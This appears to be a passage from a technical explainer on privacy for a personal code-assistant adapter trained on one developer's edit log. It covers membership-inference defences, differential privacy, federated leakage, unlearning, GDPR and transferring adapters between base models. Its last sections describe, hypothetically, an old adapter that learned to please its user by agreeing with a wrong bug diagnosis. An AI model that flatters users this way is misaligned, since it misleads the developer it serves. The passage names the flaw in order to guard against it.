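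Removing secrets before they enter the log protects against everyone in the table. The program can scan each request and edit for passwords, access keys and email addresses and replace each with a fixed placeholder. It has to make the same replacement in the prompt, the proposal and the developer's corrected version, or the adapter will learn to swap secrets for placeholders or the reverse. Redaction loses some accuracy, because the program then calculates log-ratios from a slightly different prompt than the one the assistant answered. Scanners also miss some secrets. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites work in which attackers reconstructed removed details from the surrounding text with high accuracy.

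Other defences change the training itself. Ran and colleagues tested four on Llama-2, and the table shows the best attack's AUROC against each:

| Defence | News | Chat | Medical | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the standard settings | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 | – |
| Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 0.766 | 0.721 | 0.777 | None, but no benefit |
| Dropout at 95 percent | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.691 | Very little accuracy |
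| Leaving two kinds of matrix unadapted | 0.620 | 0.628 | 0.654 | Some accuracy on medical questions |
| Differentially private training, ε = 10 | 0.539 | 0.525 | 0.527 | Worse predictions; 7 to 31 times the training time |

Dropout switches off a random share of the adapter's units at each training step, so that no small group of them can memorise an example. The usual rate is about 5 percent. A rate of 95 percent lowered the risk considerably and barely changed the loss on new text. The "up" and "gate" matrices in the next row belong to the part of each layer that processes each token separately. Both defences are easy to try on a laptop, but Ran and colleagues measured them with supervised training, and the defences may work less well with DPO or KTO.

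Making fewer passes through the log also helps, and saves time. The developer can stop training as soon as the loss on held-out decisions stops falling, which prevents the overfitting that makes the strongest attacks possible.

Yang and colleagues tried a defence made for preference tuning. They added synthetic pairs in which the preferred answer withholds an invented identifier and the rejected one discloses it. The AUROC fell from 0.804 to between 0.596 and 0.629, but the improvement was inconsistent across kinds of pair. They present the method as a way to study the trade-off, not as a guarantee.

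Merging the personal adapter with others before sharing it doesn't hide the data. *PermDoRA* (2026) reports that ordinary merging, which combines the weights directly, left adapters open to membership inference in all its tests.

### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training, whatever attack someone invents later. Let T be a training method that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two logs that differ in a single entry. T is differentially private if, for every set O of possible adapters,

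Pr[T(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Ignoring δ, seeing the adapter can multiply an attacker's odds that a record was in the log by at most e^ε. An attacker who starts at 50–50 can reach at most 62 percent certainty with ε = 0.5, 73 percent with ε = 1 and 95 percent with ε = 3. A limit of ε = 16 provides almost no protection, because the odds can grow by a factor of almost 9 million.

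The usual method changes each training step as follows:

1. **Calculate a separate gradient for each example.** Ordinary training needs only the average.
2. **Clip it.** If an example's gradient is longer than a limit C, the program shortens it to length C, so that no example can push the adapter further than that.
3. **Add noise.** The program adds up the clipped gradients and adds a random amount, in proportion to C, to every number in the sum.
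4. **Account for the budget.** Each step reveals a little more, so the program adds up the privacy cost and stops when it reaches the chosen ε.

Noise is a serious problem for a small log. Suppose the developer's program uses 16 examples per step and noise with a standard deviation of C. The sum of the 16 clipped gradients has a length of at most 16C. The adapter has 17.4 million numbers, so the noise has a length of about C × √17,400,000, or 4,170C, which is about 260 times that maximum. The noise partly cancels out over many steps because its direction changes each time, but 800 decisions allow few steps. A company with millions of records can put 4,000 in every batch, which makes the two lengths about equal.

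The method can give poor results even with a large dataset. Jiang and colleagues applied it to DPO, using a model with 3 billion weights and about 161,000 pairs. With a weak privacy guarantee (ε = 16), the model ranked the preferred answer first in 55 percent of new pairs. Ordinary DPO reached 64 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent. Training with the method also took six times as long.

Studies disagree about how well the method stops attacks in practice. In Ran and colleagues' experiments, it reduced every attack to little better than guessing. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that it did not sufficiently protect DPO models. Training on artificial preference pairs, generated under a privacy guarantee, brought attacks much closer to guessing, but a single developer's log is probably too small to generate good pairs.

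PrivDPO, Jiang and colleagues' method, protects only the verdict. It multiplies each pair's loss by a random weight that is sometimes negative but averages 1, so the errors this introduces tend to cancel over a large dataset. With ε = 1, the same model ranked 63.6 percent of new pairs correctly, about a point below ordinary DPO, and training took almost the same time. The method assumes that the prompt and both answers are public, but the developer's source files are not. Its proof also depends on the exact form of the DPO loss, so the method doesn't carry over to KTO.

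### Why privacy for the whole user cannot work here

The definition above protects one log entry. A company that trains a model on many users' data can instead protect each user's entire history by letting D and D′ differ in everything one person contributed. One person among a million barely affects the shared model, so the noise can hide that person's contribution without making the model much worse.

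In a one-user adapter, removing that user removes all the data. D is the developer's log and D′ could be anybody else's, so the definition requires the developer's log and a stranger's to produce nearly the same range of adapters. Suppose the developer likes short edits and the stranger likes sprawling ones, and training gives each of them the adapter they want with probability p. The stranger then gets a short-edit adapter with probability 1 − p, and the definition (with δ = 0) requires

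p ≤ e^ε(1 − p), which means p ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

With a privacy budget of ε = 1, training can match a person's taste at most 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. If the adapter has to learn ten separate habits and splits that budget equally among them, each gets ε = 0.1 and the limit falls to 52.5 percent, so an adapter with strong privacy for its whole user would hardly be personalized.

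The remaining protection applies to each record separately, and repetition weakens it. If each entry has ε = 1, a client's name that appears in five entries has ε = 5, and the attacker's odds can grow by a factor of about 148. ε also adds up over repeated training. A backup of the last ten adapters, each trained on the whole log with ε = 1, may have a total ε of up to 10, though more careful accounting can give a lower figure. Per-record privacy therefore works best for a remark the developer made once. It can't hide a habit, and it does little for a name or password that appears throughout the log, so the program still has to remove those before logging.

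### Sharing updates instead of data

Some methods need information from many users. C-BPO, for example, learns from other people's writing. Federated learning is one way to get part of the benefit without collecting the raw data. A server sends the current model to many devices. Each device trains it briefly on its own data and returns only the change in the weights, and the server averages these changes into a new model for everyone.

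The changes that devices send back can leak data for the same reason that an adapter can. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) tests an attack in which the server sends out a model with a hidden component that captures training text in the update. The attack worked about as well when the devices trained rank-8 LoRA updates as when they used other methods, although its own component needed a separate adapter. *MineGrad* (2026) also recovered training data by tampering with the base model and the LoRA modules that users receive. A laptop that sends nothing back would give such a server no updates to read, but the developer should still download base models only from their official source. Ran and colleagues cite an attack in which a poisoned base model made a later adapter more vulnerable to membership inference.

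Federated systems need further protection for this reason. Secure aggregation encrypts the updates so that the server can read only their sum, and differential privacy adds noise to that sum. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses federated learning with differential privacy for its next-word suggestions. In early 2024 Google reported that more than 30 Gboard models had formal privacy guarantees, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 and δ of 10⁻¹⁰. These guarantees cover everything a device contributed, which is possible because each device is one of very many. An attacker's odds can grow by a factor of at most 2.7 under the strongest guarantee and at most about 880,000 under the weakest.

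Federated learning gives every user the same model, so it doesn't replace a personal adapter, but it could supply the shared part of one. LINEUP's personal part is only eight numbers, which leaves much less personal material to store and protect than a private adapter does, though Sui and colleagues say that the histories, the numbers and the shared parts all still need access controls. In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly use structure that many users' preferences have in common to make up for small local datasets. They aim to improve accuracy, and splitting a model into shared and personal parts does not guarantee privacy without measures like Gboard's.

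Splitting the computation between two parties can expose the adapter. *VeilTune* (2026) examines systems in which one party owns the adapter and another owns the data, and they train together without showing each other either. In every system it attacked, the values the parties exchanged were enough to copy the adapter. Where those values included the model's internal representations, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99 percent of inputs in two text classification tasks. If the developer rents a server to speed up training, the server's owner may therefore be able to make a working copy of the adapter, even if the adapter file never leaves the laptop.

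## Keeping, deleting and moving what the adapter has learned

The log and the adapter can leak only while copies exist, so the developer has to decide how long to keep each one. That decision also determines whether the developer can later correct the assistant or move to a new base model. The evidence on deletion comes from models trained on public or invented data. The evidence on moving an adapter comes from benchmark histories, and the legal rules come from official European texts.

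### What to keep

Chen and colleagues distinguish three levels of retention: past inputs with the user's choices, past inputs alone, and neither. The adapter itself stays on the device in all three cases. For the developer, the options look like this:

| Kept alongside the adapter | What the developer can do later | What a thief of the files learns |
|---|---|---|
| The full log | Retrain without a bad entry, trace a habit to the decisions behind it, test new adapters on real verdicts | Every request and proposal, and the developer's verdict on it |
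| Requests and source files, without proposals or decisions | Train an adapter for a new base model to imitate the old assistant | The requests and source files |
| Nothing | Switch the adapter off, scale it down, or imitate it using public prompts | Whatever an attack can get out of the adapter |

The middle option suits film tags better than code. A film's description is public, and only the user's tag is private. In the developer's log, the source file is usually more sensitive than the verdict, so deleting only the verdicts would protect little and would prevent later corrections. A better compromise is to keep each full entry for a fixed period, such as six months, and then delete it. Deleted entries will still affect the assistant until the program also removes their influence from the adapter.

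### Why deleting an entry leaves its effect behind

Training adds many small changes together, and each depends on the ones before it. Suppose an adapter has a single weight that starts at 0, and each of two log entries moves it halfway toward 1. The first entry moves it to 0.5 and the second to 0.75. Without the first entry, the weight would have ended at 0.5, but subtracting that entry's recorded change from the final weight gives 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. A real adapter has millions of weights and hundreds of training steps, so no simple subtraction can undo one entry.

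Every adapter saved after the program trained on an entry also retains that entry's influence. The entry may have affected later log entries too, because it helped shape the edits the assistant proposed afterwards. The developer's verdicts on those edits stay in the log, so retraining without the original entry doesn't remove this indirect effect.

### Retraining, replaying and unlearning

The most reliable method is to delete the entry and train a new adapter on the rest of the log. *U-CAN* (2026), a paper on removing a few interactions from a personalized recommender, treats full retraining as the gold standard that faster methods try to approximate.

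A program that saves the adapter every week can instead restore the last adapter from before the entry and repeat the later training runs without that entry. Suppose the developer has logged 200 decisions a week for 12 weeks. Each weekly run continues from the previous adapter and makes three passes through 200 new decisions and 200 older ones. At the iPhone's measured speed, with 1,000 tokens per decision, one weekly run takes 3.75 hours, and training from scratch on the whole log takes 22.5 hours.

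| Entry to delete | Train afresh on the rest of the log | Restore an earlier adapter and train forward |
|---|---|---|
| From week 12 | 22.5 hours | 1 run, 3.75 hours |
| From week 10 | 22.5 hours | 3 runs, 11.25 hours |
| From week 7 | 22.5 hours | 6 runs, 22.5 hours |
| From week 2 | 22.5 hours | 11 runs, 41.25 hours |

Restoring is faster only for entries from the last five weeks. KTO would roughly double every figure without changing the five-week cutoff. In the meantime, the developer can use the last adapter saved before the entry was made, so the deleted entry stops affecting proposals immediately.

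Restoring rarely saves time when the unwanted entries are scattered. If a client's name appears in five entries at random points in the 12 weeks, the chance that all five fall in the last five weeks is (5/12)⁵, or about 1 percent. Keeping a separate log and adapter for each client also avoids this problem, because the developer can delete one client's log and adapter without affecting the others.

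In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) tested how precisely a program can repeat training without the deleted examples. The original run records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. The replay follows the same schedule but puts a dummy text with zero weight in place of each deleted example. With the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model, a replay that left out a random 5 percent of the data matched a separately run reference copy bit for bit. A program can't create these records after training, and updating its software may break the exact match. X also found that widely scattered deletions can require repeating nearly the whole run.

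The developer can remove an entry without an exact match, but an exact match makes errors in the procedure easy to detect. Phones may suit this method well. Chen and colleagues got identical adapters when they repeated training runs on a phone, and two phones with different processors also produced identical adapters. On graphics cards, two of their runs with the same settings differed by 2 to 3 points of accuracy on average for a given user and test set.

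To resume training exactly, the program has to save the optimizer values with each adapter, which brings each copy to about 210 megabytes. A year of weekly copies would take about 11 gigabytes. After deleting an entry, the program also has to delete every saved adapter trained on it, including copies in backups.

Approximate unlearning changes the current adapter instead of rebuilding it. One common method, which *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026) applies to LoRA weights, reverses training on the deleted examples and continues ordinary training on the others. In simplified form, the loss is

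L = L_kept − λL_deleted

where λ controls how strongly the program pushes the deleted examples away. *LUNE* (2025) instead trains an adapter on replacement answers to the prompts whose original answers it should suppress. *MAAT* (2026) works directly on an existing adapter's weights. Its experiments first taught facts to models with 3 and 4 billion weights through LoRA, then tried to remove them, all on a single consumer graphics card.

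These methods can stop a model from producing a text without removing the text's influence. X cites one study in which unlearning left substantial privacy leaks and another in which apparently forgotten behaviour quickly returned. Suppressing an edit too strongly may even reveal that it was in the training data, because a membership inference attack would detect that the adapter makes it far less likely than the base model does.

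Approximate unlearning makes the most sense when retraining is too expensive, as it is for a large central model. The developer can retrain a small adapter in a few nights, so approximate unlearning is useful mainly if the log no longer exists. Even then, the developer has to supply the text they want the adapter to forget.

### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2016), exempts people who process personal data for purely personal or household activities. Recital 18, an explanatory note to the law, describes these activities as having no connection to professional or commercial work. Someone who trains an adapter on a hobby project is probably exempt, but a developer who works for clients probably isn't, and may be responsible for the colleagues' names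 and customers' emails in the log.

A company isn't exempt merely because its users are. Recital 18 says that the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for personal processing. A controller decides why and how personal data is processed, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. A vendor that collects telemetry for its own purposes is a controller of that telemetry. It is less clear whether a vendor that only ships software and never receives data is a controller or processor.

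An employer that tells its staff to use the assistant and decides what happens to the logs is also a controller. It must limit the data to what its purpose requires and keep the data identifiable no longer than necessary. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes automated analysis or prediction of a person's work performance, preferences or behaviour. An adapter that predicts which edits one employee will accept comes close to that definition, and would fit it more clearly if the employer used the adapter to evaluate the employee.

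Article 17 gives people the right to have a controller erase their personal data without undue delay in certain cases, including when the controller no longer needs the data, when it processed the data unlawfully, or when the person has withdrawn the consent it relied on and it has no other legal ground for using the data. Exceptions apply, such as when the controller needs the data for a legal claim. If a customer's email is in the log, the controller has to delete it when a ground for erasure applies and no exception does. Whether the controller must also change the adapter depends largely on whether the adapter still contains personal data.

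The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed that question for AI models in general in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). According to the opinion, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and authorities should assess each case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training set or obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. The assessment covers all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

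The opinion never treats a model as anonymous if it was designed to provide personal data about the people it was trained on. One of its examples is a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to mimic their voice. An adapter trained to imitate one developer's choices is similar, though it produces code instead of a voice. It is therefore probably the developer's personal data.

For colleagues and customers who only appear in the log, the general test applies. The opinion lists membership inference among the attacks a controller may need to test for, and says that resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. It also lists the ratio of training data to model parameters as relevant evidence. An adapter with more than 20,000 parameters per decision would probably do poorly on that measure. A model that only employees can reach may need less testing than a public one.

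The Board's later draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), says the same data can be anonymous for one party and personal for another. An unlabelled adapter might be anonymous to a stranger but not to a colleague who recognises the developer's habits. According to Hunton's *EDPB adopts guidelines on anonymous data web scraping and blockchain*, the public consultation ends on October 30, 2026, so the final text may differ.

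One of the draft's tests is whether someone can draw a meaningful conclusion about a particular person from the data. Where nobody can trace how the conclusion arises, the EDPB suggests comparing two versions, one made with that person's records and one without. For a customer mentioned in one log entry, the program could train an adapter without the entry and check whether the same conclusion follows. The developer made every decision in the log, so anything specific that the adapter reveals about their habits must come from their own records. An adapter that fails the test needs further analysis but isn't automatically personal data.

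Neither document prescribes a technical method for erasing data from an adapter. X also leaves open whether exact replay would satisfy Article 17. A controller would have the strongest case if it retrained without the entry, deleted the affected copies and kept a record of the procedure.

### Why a new base model breaks an old adapter

An adapter's matrices fit particular matrices in one base model. Qwen3.5-2B, the successor to Qwen3-1.7B, has 24 layers instead of 28, and 18 of them use a different mechanism with different matrices. Its vocabulary is also larger, at 248,000 tokens instead of about 152,000. Many of the updates in an adapter trained on Qwen3-1.7B therefore have no corresponding matrix in Qwen3.5-2B.

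Even if every matrix keeps its shape, the old adapter may work poorly. Training fitted BA to the inputs that each layer received in the old model, and new base weights change those inputs. Chen and colleagues copied personal film-tagging adapters from Qwen3-4B to a later version with the same architecture. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and 23 percent of previously correct answers became wrong. *ReLoRA* (2026) found that an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B performed worse on every updated version than on the original.

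Some methods try to convert the adapter's weights. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes moving an adapter between different models without training data. *GRAFT* (2026) uses the old adapter as a starting point for further training on the new model. It also describes LoRA-X, which restricts an adapter during training to make it easier to convert later. These approaches don't always help. When Chen and colleagues implemented LoRASuite, a published conversion method, for an upgrade from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini, the new model tagged 8.9 percent of films correctly with the converted adapter and 26.3 percent with no adapter.

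Upgrades are frequent enough for this to matter. Apple's on-device model changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026. On a laptop with an open model, the developer can postpone the problem by keeping the old base model, but then misses the new one's improvements.

### Heirloom: the old assistant teaches the new one

Chen and colleagues propose Heirloom, a method that transfers the old assistant's behaviour instead of its weights. The phone runs the old base model with the personal adapter on stored inputs and saves the answers. It then unloads the old model, loads the new one and trains a new adapter to give the same answers, so only one base model has to fit in memory at a time.

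For film tagging, the saved answer is a probability for each of 15 tags. Training reduces the difference between the old model's probabilities, p_old, and the new model's, p_new:

L = Σ p_old(tag) · log [p_old(tag) / p_new(tag)]

The sum covers all 15 tags, and the loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If the old model gave similar probabilities to "dark comedy" and "violence", the new one learns to do the same. Using all the probabilities gave accuracy 1.8 to 3.3 points higher than using only the most likely tag. It also avoids comparing the two models' vocabularies token by token.

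The main test used 19 people who had each tagged 92 to 251 films. Each new adapter started from a "vendor's adapter", trained on films tagged by other people. The table shows the change in accuracy from the old personal model, in percentage points. The old model scored 54.3, 58.9 and 57.0 percent before the three upgrades.

| Method on the new base model | Personal data kept | Qwen, 1.7B to 2B | Qwen, 4B to 4B | Phi |
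|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's adapter only | None | −15.4 | −12.1 | −13.7 |
| Retrieval of eight tagged films | Inputs and tags | −15.0 | −9.1 | −6.2 |
| Retraining | Inputs and tags | +2.4 | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| Heirloom, stored inputs | Inputs | +1.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Heirloom, public prompts | None | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| Heirloom, non-personal teacher | Inputs | −10.6 | −15.0 | −14.1 |

With stored inputs and no tags, Heirloom kept the old accuracy and came within 1.7 points of retraining. Most of the benefit came from the personal adapter. When the old base model taught the new one using only the vendor's adapter (last row), the personal habits disappeared.

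Heirloom works so well with stored inputs partly because the old adapter trained on those films and so reproduces the user's own tags for them more often than for new films. This helps accuracy but weakens the privacy case for deleting the tags, because anyone with the films, the old base model and the adapter could recover many of the tags. A deleted log entry can also influence the new adapter this way, so the developer should retrain the old adapter without any unwanted entries before the upgrade.

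In a second test, keeping enough inputs mattered more than keeping the users' choices. The test involved predicting star ratings for 100 people, with 450 training reviews each. On the 4B upgrade, Heirloom gained 0.7 points with all the inputs but lost 0.9 with only 128. Retraining with the ratings gained 1.3 points.

On a OnePlus 15 phone with a cooling fan, the 4B film-tagging upgrade took 38 minutes and 20 percent of the battery for a user with 83 stored films. Retraining with tags took about 10 minutes and 5 percent of the battery, because it needed two passes through the data instead of eight. With no stored inputs, Heirloom used 512 public prompts, which took about two hours and an estimated 60 percent of the battery.

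The developer's case is harder than any of these tests. The histories came from a public benchmark without usable dates, so the researchers split most of them at random instead of testing on later choices. They also tested only single upgrades, and small losses could add up over several. Two of the three tasks had a short list of possible answers.

The third task, writing headlines for ten people, is closest to writing code. The old model writes headlines, and the new model trains on them. With up to 512 stored articles, Heirloom changed the ROUGE-L score by −0.35 and +0.22 points on the two Qwen upgrades, while retraining on the full history improved it by 0.45 and 1.21. A code edit is much longer than a headline and has to run. If the new base model writes better code than the old one, training it on the old assistant's edits could also make its code worse.

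A developer who still has the log should therefore retrain the adapter on the new base model. The program has to recalculate the stored reference probabilities, since they came from the old base model, and the new adapter has to pass the whole update test.

### Old habits in a new model

Chen and colleagues found that Heirloom tended to preserve the old model's answers, both right and wrong, whereas retraining corrected more of the wrong ones. On the smaller Qwen upgrade, 14 percent of previously correct answers became wrong with Heirloom and 21 percent with retraining. Preserving old answers is useful if the old assistant was good.

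Heirloom is harmful if the old adapter had learned to please the user. Suppose a developer thinks a database query causes the login crash and the old assistant agrees, while the new base model would correctly identify the password form as the cause. Heirloom would train the new model to agree with the developer too. The film-tagging test can't reveal this problem, because the user's own tag is always the right answer.

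Retraining on the log can bring back the same habit, since the log contains the approvals that taught it. But the developer can remove entries that an audit found wrong, or leave out all decisions about diagnoses. If the developer has only the adapter and stored inputs, the program can still test the old assistant's edits and discard those that fail before the new model learns from them. If the new base model corrects a wrong diagnosis in the update test and the adapted model doesn't, the developer is better off starting again with a written profile.
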